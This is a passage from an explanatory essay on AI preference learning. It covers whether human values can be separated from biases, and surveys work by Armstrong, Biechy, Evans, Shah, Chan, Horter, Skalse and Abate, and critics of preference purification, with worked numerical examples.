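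The reversed pair is also harder to dismiss in preference learning than in physics. Armstrong noted that (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), so simplicity cannot reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposite. Kokotajlo answered that anyone can reverse two parts of a scientific theory so that the changes cancel, and that Occam's razor still works. But in physics such a reversal is often harmless. If physicists had called electrons positive and protons negative, their predictions would be the same. Reversing Anna's planner and reward function also leaves every prediction the same, but a machine that acts on the reversed reward function would serve her the wrong drinks.

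Armstrong doubts that there is a fact about the correct division that could be found by looking for the simplest one. He regards dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward function as a case of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats something as having beliefs and goals because doing so is useful. Dennett wanted to predict behaviour, whereas Armstrong wants to learn what people prefer and satisfy those preferences. He argues that physicists could solve their problem with unlimited data and computing power, but that someone dividing up human behaviour with the same resources would still have decisions to make.

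Kokotajlo was less sure of this, but he too suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient. A better theory of the brain will probably describe many components instead of two. People will then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

Choosing the simplest explanation does sometimes seem to reveal a motive. Kokotajlo describes a donor who gives small amounts, conspicuously, to ineffective charities. We could say that the donor wants to help the poor and add a special excuse for each oddity, or that the donor wants to look generous. The second explanation is shorter, and many people would find it more convincing.

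The life ratings offer no such contrast. A program adds up the pleasantness of the years, divides by their number and reports the result, whether it describes raters who value a life's average year or raters who value the total but fail to account for length. The two descriptions differ only in whether the reward function or the planner does the dividing, and moving that step from one to the other barely changes the program's length.

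### What a complete model of the brain would add

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, so information from inside the brain would be new evidence. In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Steven Byrnes guessed that even a complete and perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that takes in a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

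Armstrong's later answer was much the same. An observer can know what a system does in every situation without knowing how its program works, or know how the program works without knowing what its parts are for. Simplicity helps with the first gap, because it favours some programs over others that behave identically, but it does not close the second. In a diagram of a brain, two modules might receive observations and pass signals to a third, which selects actions. Either of the first two could be labelled "beliefs" and the other "preferences". An observer could even reduce both modules to wires and count everything else as the action selector. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins.

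A commenter objected that separating out preferences often makes a description shorter. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, someone who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal can describe the change in a sentence, while someone without the idea of a goal would have to describe how every player's movements changed. Armstrong thought this worth investigating empirically. The example is a good reason to think that goals are more than a convenient label, but it doesn't show which goals people have, because one could describe the switch just as briefly by assuming that each team wants to concede and always does the opposite of what it wants.

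To attach the right labels, a designer has to assume something about preferences, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough. Someone tells the system that a particular case of anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. The system can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, and learn the rest from them. Without this start, it could treat these texts as more behaviour to predict, much as a listener might hear a dishonest politician's speech without believing it.

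In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, seem to reuse part of the machinery of disgust. Armstrong also considers anchoring to be formally very close to a taste. People may offer more for chocolates when they are hungry or after seeing a high number. A brain model might show a signal that raises the offer in both cases, but most people would call only the effect of the number a bias. A system that learned from a few examples would then misclassify new cases, and greater intelligence would not help, because the categories would be poorly defined.

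Current language models learn from this kind of text and can explain why psychologists regard anchoring as a bias. This supports the optimistic scenario in cases where people agree, but it helps less where they disagree, as they may about the value of some extra, mildly pleasant years.

Armstrong considers another shortcut. People interpret one another easily, so researchers might find the part of the brain that does this and use it to interpret everyone else's behaviour. But that part may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain, and researchers would already need an account of how people understand minds to recognise it. Even if they found it, the results could depend on whose brain they used, because people judge the same behaviour differently.

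### Where mental structure can help

Still, knowing an agent's internal structure can distinguish between explanations that fit the same act. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* describes a poker player, Alice, who can fold or call Bob's bet. If she calls, she may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob's affection and expect to lose to him.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Alice combines two numbers. One, h₁, depends on her cards, and the other, h₂, depends on how Bob behaves:

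P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

Suppose h₁ is 0.9 because few hands could beat Alice's, and h₂ is 0.2 because Bob looks confident. One version of Alice has a = 1 and calls if P is above 0.5. Another has a = 0 and calls if P is below 0.5. Both call with this hand, but the first seems to trust her cards and want to win, while the second seems to trust Bob's confidence and want to lose. A model of her brain could show which rule she uses, although watching her play more hands might also show this.

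The rule alone is still open to interpretation. If the second Alice thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff, a low h₂ is a sign that she expects to win, and she is calling for the money after all. Armstrong would decide by looking at how h₂ changes. If Alice corrects it in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is probably an estimate of his hand.

His other example comes from Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a teammate's clue. Bob says "Aquatic" and means "Dolphin". Alice picks "New York" because her model of Bob's associations puts that coastal city closest to the clue, and the model gets less accurate with every round. If we look only at the game, she might be losing on purpose. But if this model is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it is more natural to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing.

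Both examples depend on access to more than behaviour. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong notes that two algorithms with identical outputs can use different internal models, so direct access to the mind can distinguish people whom no behavioural test could. Brain scans already give researchers a little of this access by showing, to some extent, how the brain handles particular concepts.

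June Ku has tried to write the complete rule that Byrnes asked about. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world and the brains in it. Ku's program looks for a decision algorithm that matches the structure of the brain's causal processes and concisely describes the brain's behaviour. It also applies the philosophical *principle of charity*, which favours interpretations that make a person coherent and rational. Ku then defines the person's rational values as those they would reach if they made better decisions about what to value, by their own standards and without unrelated distortions.

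This proposal is unusually explicit. Charity would presumably rule out the interpretation that Anna hates tea and always picks what she hates, but it is a normative assumption about people rather than a fact about their neurons. In a discussion of *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how anyone would measure distortion of a person's values, which seems to require already knowing those values.

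The life ratings raise the same difficulty. If scans showed that raters compute an average and never a total, that would rule out the possibility that they compute the total correctly and then misreport it. But it would not show whether they leave out length because they do not care about it or because they overlook it.

### A biased user who looks unbiased

An observer can also intervene in what people experience. Biechy and colleagues study when this reveals a bias that ordinary observation cannot. Their user chooses repeatedly between options, such as restaurants, and each visit either succeeds or fails. Option k succeeds with probability μ_k. A user with a fixed perceptual bias recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. This user therefore experiences a visit to option k as a success with probability

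ν_k = u × μ_k + v × (1 − μ_k)

Suppose u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, and the two restaurants really succeed 80% and 50% of the time. The user's experience of them is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose restaurants succeed 78% and 60% of the time. Both users start with the same beliefs and choose by *Thompson sampling*: they draw a guess at each option's success rate from their current beliefs, then pick the option with the highest guess. The proof goes one visit at a time:

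1. Before the first visit, the two users have the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of picking each restaurant.
2. Whichever restaurant they pick, they have the same chance of experiencing a success.
3. Two users who have made the same choices and had the same experiences update to the same beliefs, so they again have the same chance of picking each restaurant.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that every sequence of choices, however long, is equally probable for both users.

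Any test that uses only the choices must therefore flag both users as biased equally often. If it wrongly flags the unbiased user 30% of the time, it misses the biased one 70% of the time. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user were correct about half the time, the same as guessing.

The user in this example still ends up favouring the better restaurant, but a different bias can reverse the order. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the user experiences the two restaurants as succeeding 40% and 55% of the time and drifts towards the worse one. A system that assumed these choices were unbiased would recommend the wrong restaurant.

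The proof works only if the observer does not know how good the restaurants are. In the simulations, an observer who also saw which visits succeeded could tell the two users apart.

### What a run of failures reveals

People with *confirmation bias* discount evidence against what they already believe, so their bias changes with their beliefs. In the model of Biechy and colleagues, such a user recognises every success. If the user expects an option to succeed with probability m, they recognise a failure with probability at most

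C × (1 − m)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects success half the time notices at most a quarter of the failures. A user who expects it 90% of the time notices at most 1%.

This can trap the user. In one simulation, the best of four options succeeded 80% of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user got stuck on an option that succeeded only half the time and became almost certain that it always succeeded. Compared with always choosing the best option, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

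The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. The observer forces one option to fail many times in a row and checks whether the user still picks it. Suppose the user's initial belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, for an expected success rate of 5/6, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects 5/22, or 23%, and will probably try something else. A user with a strong confirmation bias may experience all 16 as successes and expect 21/22, or 95%.

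Biechy and colleagues prove that if the biased user starts out confident enough, a finite run of failures separates the two types to any accuracy that this confidence allows. In one setting, their formula guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after 260 failures, but in simulations of that setting, about 16 were enough to classify 95% of users correctly. When the observer could not force the user's choice and had to wait for them to pick the option, reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds. Unbiased users then went through an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1, because they soon moved on from that option.

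These numbers come from simulating an extreme bias, with C = 0.01 and p = 2. A user with this bias who expects success 83% of the time notices fewer than one failure in 3,000. With C = 4, the gentler test did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds, although forcing the user's choices still worked in about 24 rounds.

The test can fail completely if the bias is fixed. Suppose a user misses half of the successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0). This user experiences every forced failure as a failure, and so responds exactly as an unbiased user in the matching environment would, however many failures the observer forces. If v is 0.3, the biased user experiences about three in ten forced failures as successes, while the unbiased user experiences none. The two then differ, but Biechy and colleagues do not prove how many failures it takes to tell them apart. They also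 leave open whether an observer who only watches could detect confirmation bias.

Biechy and colleagues have not tried the test on people, only on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in the role of the user. When given an account of a strong record of past success, the model reported clear failures as successes up to 35% of the time. Human users might become annoyed or distrustful after 16 failures in a row, or leave. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes. They add that identifying a bias does not correct it.

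### Why persistence counts as an error

In this model the user wants successes, the observer knows which visits succeeded, and the bias affects only how the user perceives the results, so returning to a failing option is evidence of a mistake. Outside the model, someone who returns to a restaurant after 16 bad dinners may be misjudging the dinners or may be loyal to the owner. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals can also shape choices, and that their guarantees hold only within the model. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows the person's full policy, which covers every situation, including how the person reacts to 16 bad dinners. Under the greedy pair, the return visits would still be exactly what the person wants.

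The model also cannot be used to measure how heavily people weigh bad outcomes against good ones. Every visit is either a success or a failure, so a diner who minds a bad dinner as much as they enjoy a good one and a diner who minds it three times as much both do best by choosing the option that succeeds most often. An experimenter could tell these diners apart by offering a choice between a restaurant that is sometimes wonderful and sometimes awful and one that is always acceptable. If both diners know the odds, their choices could show how much weight each gives to a bad dinner, but not whether the extra weight is part of what the diner values or a mistake in pursuing it.

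For the life ratings, an experimenter could check whether people notice the extra years, for example by asking how long each life lasted or by making the difference more prominent. If the ratings then changed, some raters had probably overlooked the difference. If people stated both lengths correctly and still preferred the shorter life, a mistake about length would not explain their ratings.

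## The view that human errors can be modelled and removed

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for every conceivable planner, including one that makes a person always do what they like least. Many researchers accept the theorem but think a learner can do well without considering every planner. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors, and a designer can build a model of these errors into the learner or have it learn them from examples. In Anna's case, two weak assumptions ruled out three of the five explanations for her tea drinking. A few more assumptions might be enough to find the right explanation in most ordinary cases.

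### Inferring a preference that temptation hides

Some people smoke every day while wishing they could quit. A learner that allows only for random errors will predict their behaviour well and conclude that they want to smoke. To avoid this mistake, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a learner that infers people's preferences together with two kinds of systematic error: false beliefs and inconsistency over time (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2015).

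They model inconsistency as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

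A *naive* planner does not foresee such changes of mind, while a *sophisticated* planner does. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person walking to lunch. The naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

A simple preference does not explain the naive walker's route. Someone who only wanted doughnuts would have gone to the branch of the same shop closer to the starting point. If the walker is naive, they must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when the shop is near.

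The learner makes this inference with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Each θ describes a possible walker, including what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future and how noisy their choices are. The learner calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed route. The prior, P(θ), gives equal probability to every parameter value within set ranges. It gives zero probability to walkers who always do what they like least, so the learner avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations.

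In one test, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and once took the longer route to the cafe. The learner gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and had to treat the cafe trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people about the same three trips, and 27 of them (54%) thought the walker preferred the cafe. That is too close to half to show that people generally share the learner's inference. Another experiment gives stronger evidence that they do. Its 120 participants had already seen the walker choose the cafe on earlier trips, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. People who had not seen those earlier trips more often suggested a mistaken belief or a different preference, for instance that the walker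 did not know about the nearer doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues define a person's preferences as their utilities before discounting, so the extra appeal of a nearby doughnut is a bias by definition, not something the learner discovers to be an error. Someone could object that the walker really wants doughnuts more when they are close. Most people would probably reject this objection in the case of a smoker who wants to quit, and the method relies on that kind of agreement.

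### Learning how people plan from examples

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include, and a wrong choice can mislead the learner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

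Shah and colleagues therefore train a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out doing this without assumptions, they assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still leaves the possibility that the person always does what they like least, so they add one of two further assumptions:

- **Some known rewards.** The learner knows what the person is trying to achieve in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from these tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
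- **A near-optimal start.** The person is close to making the best choices. The network begins as an imitation of an optimal planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. There were six types of people: flawless planners, naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, those who saw only nearby rewards, and those who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a variant that chose partly at random.

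The researchers gave the learner 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known rewards, they also gave it the rewards for 7,000 of them, and it had to infer the rest. To score an inferred reward function, they found the best route according to that function and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that route earned. The table gives averages over the twelve simulated people.

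| Learner's assumption about people | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|
| They make no errors | 67.0% |
| They are noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner with a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learned planner with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The learner with neither further assumption predicted 72.4% of a flawless planner's moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started near-optimal. Despite its better predictions, its reward function was almost useless as a guide to what the person wanted.

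When the simulated person was flawless, the neural network with known rewards earned 86.9% of the possible reward, while a learner that used an exact planner instead of the network earned 98.1%. But when the person chose partly at random, the learner with the exact planner earned only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least until networks become better at planning, learners should combine data with what psychologists already know about people's biases.

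They consider it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. People often use special rules of thumb for particular kinds of decision, so a planner learned from how someone shops might not describe how they choose a medical treatment.

### Errors that make preferences easier to see

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some errors reveal what a person wants rather than hide it, if the learner knows which error the person is making.

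In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally. The learner had to choose between four possible reward functions. It learned almost nothing from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, but drivers who planned three steps ahead gave it about enough information to narrow the four to two.

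Random errors can help in the same way. If Anna never makes a mistake, she always picks tea over coffee, whether she likes it slightly more or much more. If she is noisy-rational with β = 1, she picks tea 73% of the time when tea's score is 1 point higher and 95% of the time when it is 3 points higher. The learner can then work out how much more she likes tea from how often she picks coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a learner can infer the reward function completely from noisy choices but learn nothing about it from perfect ones.

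Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about people who have to decide without knowing all the facts. If tests always showed who was ill, a doctor would treat only the ill patients, however she weighed missed illnesses against unnecessary treatments. If the tests leave some doubt and she treats anyone with at least a 20% chance of being ill, her choices imply that a missed illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell show that uncertain decisions can identify this trade-off exactly even when the person does not decide optimally. Their framework counts the trade-off as part of the doctor's preferences.

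Chan and colleagues make the opposite choice about a similar pattern. They represent each bias as a change to the *Bellman equation*, which calculates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. For loss aversion, they replace each reward r with

f(r) = log(1 + r) if r is positive

f(r) = −c × log(1 + |r|) if r is negative

With c = 2, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. To model *duration neglect*, the tendency to overlook how long an experience lasts, they replace the sum of the rewards over time with a rule that can depend only on the highest reward. They classify both patterns as irrational.

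They also note that planning with the loss-averse formula is equivalent to planning without bias for the reward f(r), so someone who mistakenly doubles every loss will make the same choices as someone who really minds losses twice as much. The learner could infer the original rewards only because the researchers had built in the assumption that the doubling was an error. Of the biases they tried in randomly generated environments, loss aversion was the only one that never made the reward easier to infer.

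Using the wrong model of human error can make a learner's inferences much worse. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat systematically biased people as noisy-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It often did much better when it knew the right kind of bias, even if it didn't know the exact strength. For short-sighted people, even a model of short-sightedness that differed somewhat from theirs helped.

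The researchers simulated all these people because they could not check a real person's reward function. Asking people what they wanted might have produced answers with the same biases as their choices.

### Errors that fade with experience

People also make mistakes because they are still learning what they like. Someone new to a film service may try many genres before settling on thrillers, and a system that assumes the early choices reflect their tastes will get those tastes wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what a system can infer from a person whose choices improve over time.

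They first consider a *no-regret* learner, someone whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a system that recommends whatever this person chose last will lose at most 1 more than the person in total, over any number of rounds.

But the system cannot always learn how the person would rank the other options. A viewer who always picks thrillers makes no mistakes if only thrillers are worth watching, and also makes none if every genre is equally good. Any reward function the system infers will be far from the true one in at least one of these cases. If the service loses its thrillers, the system will have no basis for choosing what to recommend next.

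The system can learn more if the viewer is noisy-rational and their estimates of each genre gradually approach its true value. This viewer still picks other genres now and then, so the system can compare how often they pick each one. If they pick comedies 30% of the time and documentaries 10% of the time, then with β = 1 the system estimates that comedies score ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1 points, higher than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the viewer learns quickly enough, the system's average error also shrinks, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices.

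The result assumes that experience eventually corrects every systematic error. This is plausible for films, since people find out after each one whether they enjoyed it. People who rate whole lives get no such feedback, so repeating the task would not necessarily bring their ratings closer to what they value.

### Giving less weight to biased ratings

Horter and colleagues apply an error model to RLHF. Lowering β for every rating does not correct a mistake that most raters share, so they lower it only for ratings that appear biased. A language model looks at each comparison and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The reward model then uses

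β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a rating has lost half its weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around that level.

For example, let θ = 0.5 and k = 10. A rating with D = 0.7 gets a β of about 0.12, and one with D = 0.3 gets about 0.88. Suppose three people choose the wrong answer to the Linda problem, each with D = 0.7, and one chooses the right answer, with D = 0.3. When the two answers start with equal scores, each rating changes the scores in proportion to its β. The β values of the three wrong ratings add up to about 0.36, less than the 0.88 of the right one, so the right answer ends up with the higher score.

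With eight wrong ratings for each right one, the wrong answer would win. It would also win if nobody chose the right answer, because a low β weakens a rating but never reverses it. The method therefore needs some raters who avoid the bias. It bases each rating's weight on the choice as well as the question, so these raters keep most of their weight even on questions that mislead nearly everyone else.

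Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The CogBias dataset has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, all of which they used except stereotyping. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They then simulated biased raters, rather than collecting ratings from people, by marking the biased answer as preferred in half or more of the comparisons.

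They then used the resulting reward models to train Mistral-7B, a small language model that had answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly before this training. The table shows its results afterwards.

| Biased ratings per correct rating | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

At three to one, fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1. The BRU results were similar. The adjusted version got 49.2% correct and the others got 9% to 10%, but the test had only 21 questions.

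The improvement depended heavily on how often the language model that judged the ratings recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

The researchers also used the correct answers to help the judge. They gave it 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias and reversed its verdicts on the kinds of bias it tended to get backwards. They chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct ratings from biased ones. This is reasonable when correct answers exist, but it means the method learns what counts as an error partly from labels that someone has supplied.

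Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences, which biases can hide. They acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model overrule what people say they prefer. Their defence is that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem. They also mention that people's greater sensitivity to losses than to equal gains may distort ratings. The defence is weaker there, because experiments can show that people have this sensitivity but not that it is a mistake.

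### How wrong a nearly correct model can be

No error model will match people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. A designer therefore needs to know whether a small mistake in the error model causes only a small mistake in the inferred values.

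Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that it can cause a very large one. They call the model that the learner assumes f and the one that actually produces the person's behaviour g. They measure the distance d between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means that the two rankings are almost unrelated. The main condition for the learner to be safe is that

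if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Here R₂ is what the person values, R₁ is what the learner infers, and ε is the largest acceptable error.

Skalse and Abate show that a learner using the noisy-rational model is safe in this sense exactly when people depart from the model only in ways that a small change in their reward function could also have produced. A wrong value of β meets this condition, as Skalse and Abate (2023) had shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because it does not change the order in which the learner ranks policies. This fits what Horter and colleagues found when they tried different fixed values of β.

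A wrong discount rate fails the test, however small the error. To see why, suppose a person can go straight to a destination, which is worth 1 to them, or make a two-step detour, which is worth nothing. The learner assumes that they value a reward one step later at 0.90 of its immediate value, but the true figure is 0.89. From the person's choices, the learner correctly infers that the direct route is better by 1. Two of the reward functions that would explain this are:

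- Both steps of the detour are worth 0.
- The first step is worth 900 and the second −1,000. At the assumed rate, the total is 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0.

The learner cannot tell these apart. If it picks the one with large rewards, and a system then plans for the person at their true rate, the detour appears to be worth 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10. The system recommends the detour over the direct route, which is worth 1. If the two rates were closer together, larger rewards would produce the same reversal. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a learner that is slightly wrong about where the person's actions lead.

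This is a worst case, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail the test. The bad explanation in the example is also strange, since it uses rewards of about a thousand to explain a choice worth 1. If the learner knew that no single reward was larger than 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, and the system would still recommend the direct route. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction as a possible solution, but it can work only if it doesn't rule out the true reward function.

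Restricting the size of reward functions does not help with every kind of error. Skalse and Abate also prove that, among all reward functions of a given overall size, two can produce almost identical behaviour and still rank policies in nearly opposite ways. A slight error in observing the person's behaviour could then lead the learner to the wrong reward function.

The simulations by Chan and colleagues are more encouraging, since a roughly correct model of a bias often worked well on average. But the learner in their random environments had only 64 reward functions to choose from. The neural networks used in RLHF can represent vastly more, so a larger number of strange explanations may fit the data. The theorems mean that accurate predictions do not establish that the inferred values are right, even when the error model is nearly correct. They do not show how often a learner would settle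 on one of the strange explanations.

### Where the correct answers come from

Each of these methods needs a standard for judging whether it has recovered what people want. Probability theory provides one for the Linda problem, and in the simulations the researchers wrote the true reward functions themselves. Evans and colleagues had no known correct answer for their walker's preferences, so they compared the learner's conclusions with the conclusions other people drew. They hoped later work would find a better standard.

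Parts of a judgment about how good a life is can be checked against facts. An experimenter can correct a rater who misreads a life's length, and people living through the extra years could report how pleasant they are. But these facts don't settle whether to judge the life by the total or the average pleasantness of its years.

A designer could follow Shah and colleagues and train the learner on cases with known answers. For example, nearly everyone would agree that a long, happy life is better than an equally long one full of pain. But adding and averaging both give this answer, so the learner cannot infer from such cases which rule is right. The two rules give different answers only in cases where the right answer is disputed, such as whether adding some mildly pleasant years to a wonderful life makes it better.

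Another possible standard is consistency, which could be used to identify a rater who reverses their ranking when the same two lives appear in a different order. But always averaging is as consistent as always adding, since both rules give every life a single score. Under a stricter principle, that adding something good never makes a life worse, preferring the shorter life would be an error. However, anyone who thinks a life's average quality is what matters would reject that principle, so it is not a neutral test.

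Some economists propose reconstructing what people would choose if they reasoned without errors, but this again requires a way to recognise the errors. A language model like the one Horter and colleagues used could do this, but it might well flag the preference for the shorter life as biased, because psychologists often list duration neglect among people's errors. The reward model would then give less weight to the raters who preferred the shorter life, even if they had noticed the extra years and thought the life was better without them.

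## The view that there are no true preferences beneath inconsistent judgments

Methods for correcting human errors assume that people have true values beneath the errors. Some economists and philosophers doubt this, at least where choices change with details that seem irrelevant. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug as a gift and then decided whether to sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. One explanation is loss aversion, since the sellers see giving up the mug as a loss.

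In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) agree that this gap seems irrational, but point out that the experiment does not establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. If neither figure is wrong, the mug has no true value to these students for a learner to find.

### Reconstructing choices without the errors

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult when those preferences depend on the situation. One response is *preference purification*, in which the economist reconstructs what a person would choose if they made no reasoning errors. The economist then uses these reconstructed preferences to judge what makes the person better off.

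In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a way to do this with numbers. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about medical risks. The doctor fits a model to the answers to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more heavily the patient weighs losses than gains. The doctor then sets both to neutral values and picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

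Suppose a treatment is equally likely to improve the patient's health by 3 units or to worsen it by 2, and the patient counts losses double. By the patient's own weights, the treatment is worth

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 2 = −0.5

and the patient would refuse it. With equal weights it is worth 0.5, so the doctor should go ahead. The method treats the patient's negativity weighting as part of the planner and removes it.

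Infante and colleagues doubt that such corrections remove errors. Someone who acts as if a 1% risk were larger would probably still answer "1%" if asked the size of the risk. Their choices depart from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, but this does not identify a step where their reasoning went wrong.

People who hold this view accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest one. The prices provide a standard that does not depend on anyone's tastes, as probability theory does for the Linda problem. No such standard determines what a mug is worth to someone.

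### The cafeteria and the agent in the shell

The best-known example in this debate is a cafeteria described by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices. The cafeteria's director knows that customers tend to take whatever is in the most prominent place. She has to put something there, so she cannot avoid influencing them. Sunstein and Thaler advise her to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgment. They take this judgment to be what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

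Infante and colleagues test this standard on an invented customer, Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They imagine a second person, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. If Sunstein and Thaler are right, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers. The argument that it may not runs as follows:

1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake and fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy each.
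2. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and his reasons may not determine how.
3. If they do not, he has no overall preference, but like Joe he feels drawn to whatever is at the front.
4. He violates no principle of sound reasoning by following that inclination.
5. His choice can therefore change with the display, and the director cannot use it to decide on one.

Someone might object at the second step that a fully rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking where his reasons ran out. Infante and colleagues reply that an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking reveals nothing about Joe.

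They conclude that purification treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. The shell passes on incomplete information, miscalculates and fails to carry out the agent's decisions, and the economist tries to work out what the agent wanted. They know of no psychological theory that supports this picture. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but the reflective kind is not clearly the inner agent. It probably evolved later, as a support for automatic thinking, so there is no particular reason to expect it to produce a consistent set of preferences by itself.

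### Consistency without an inner agent

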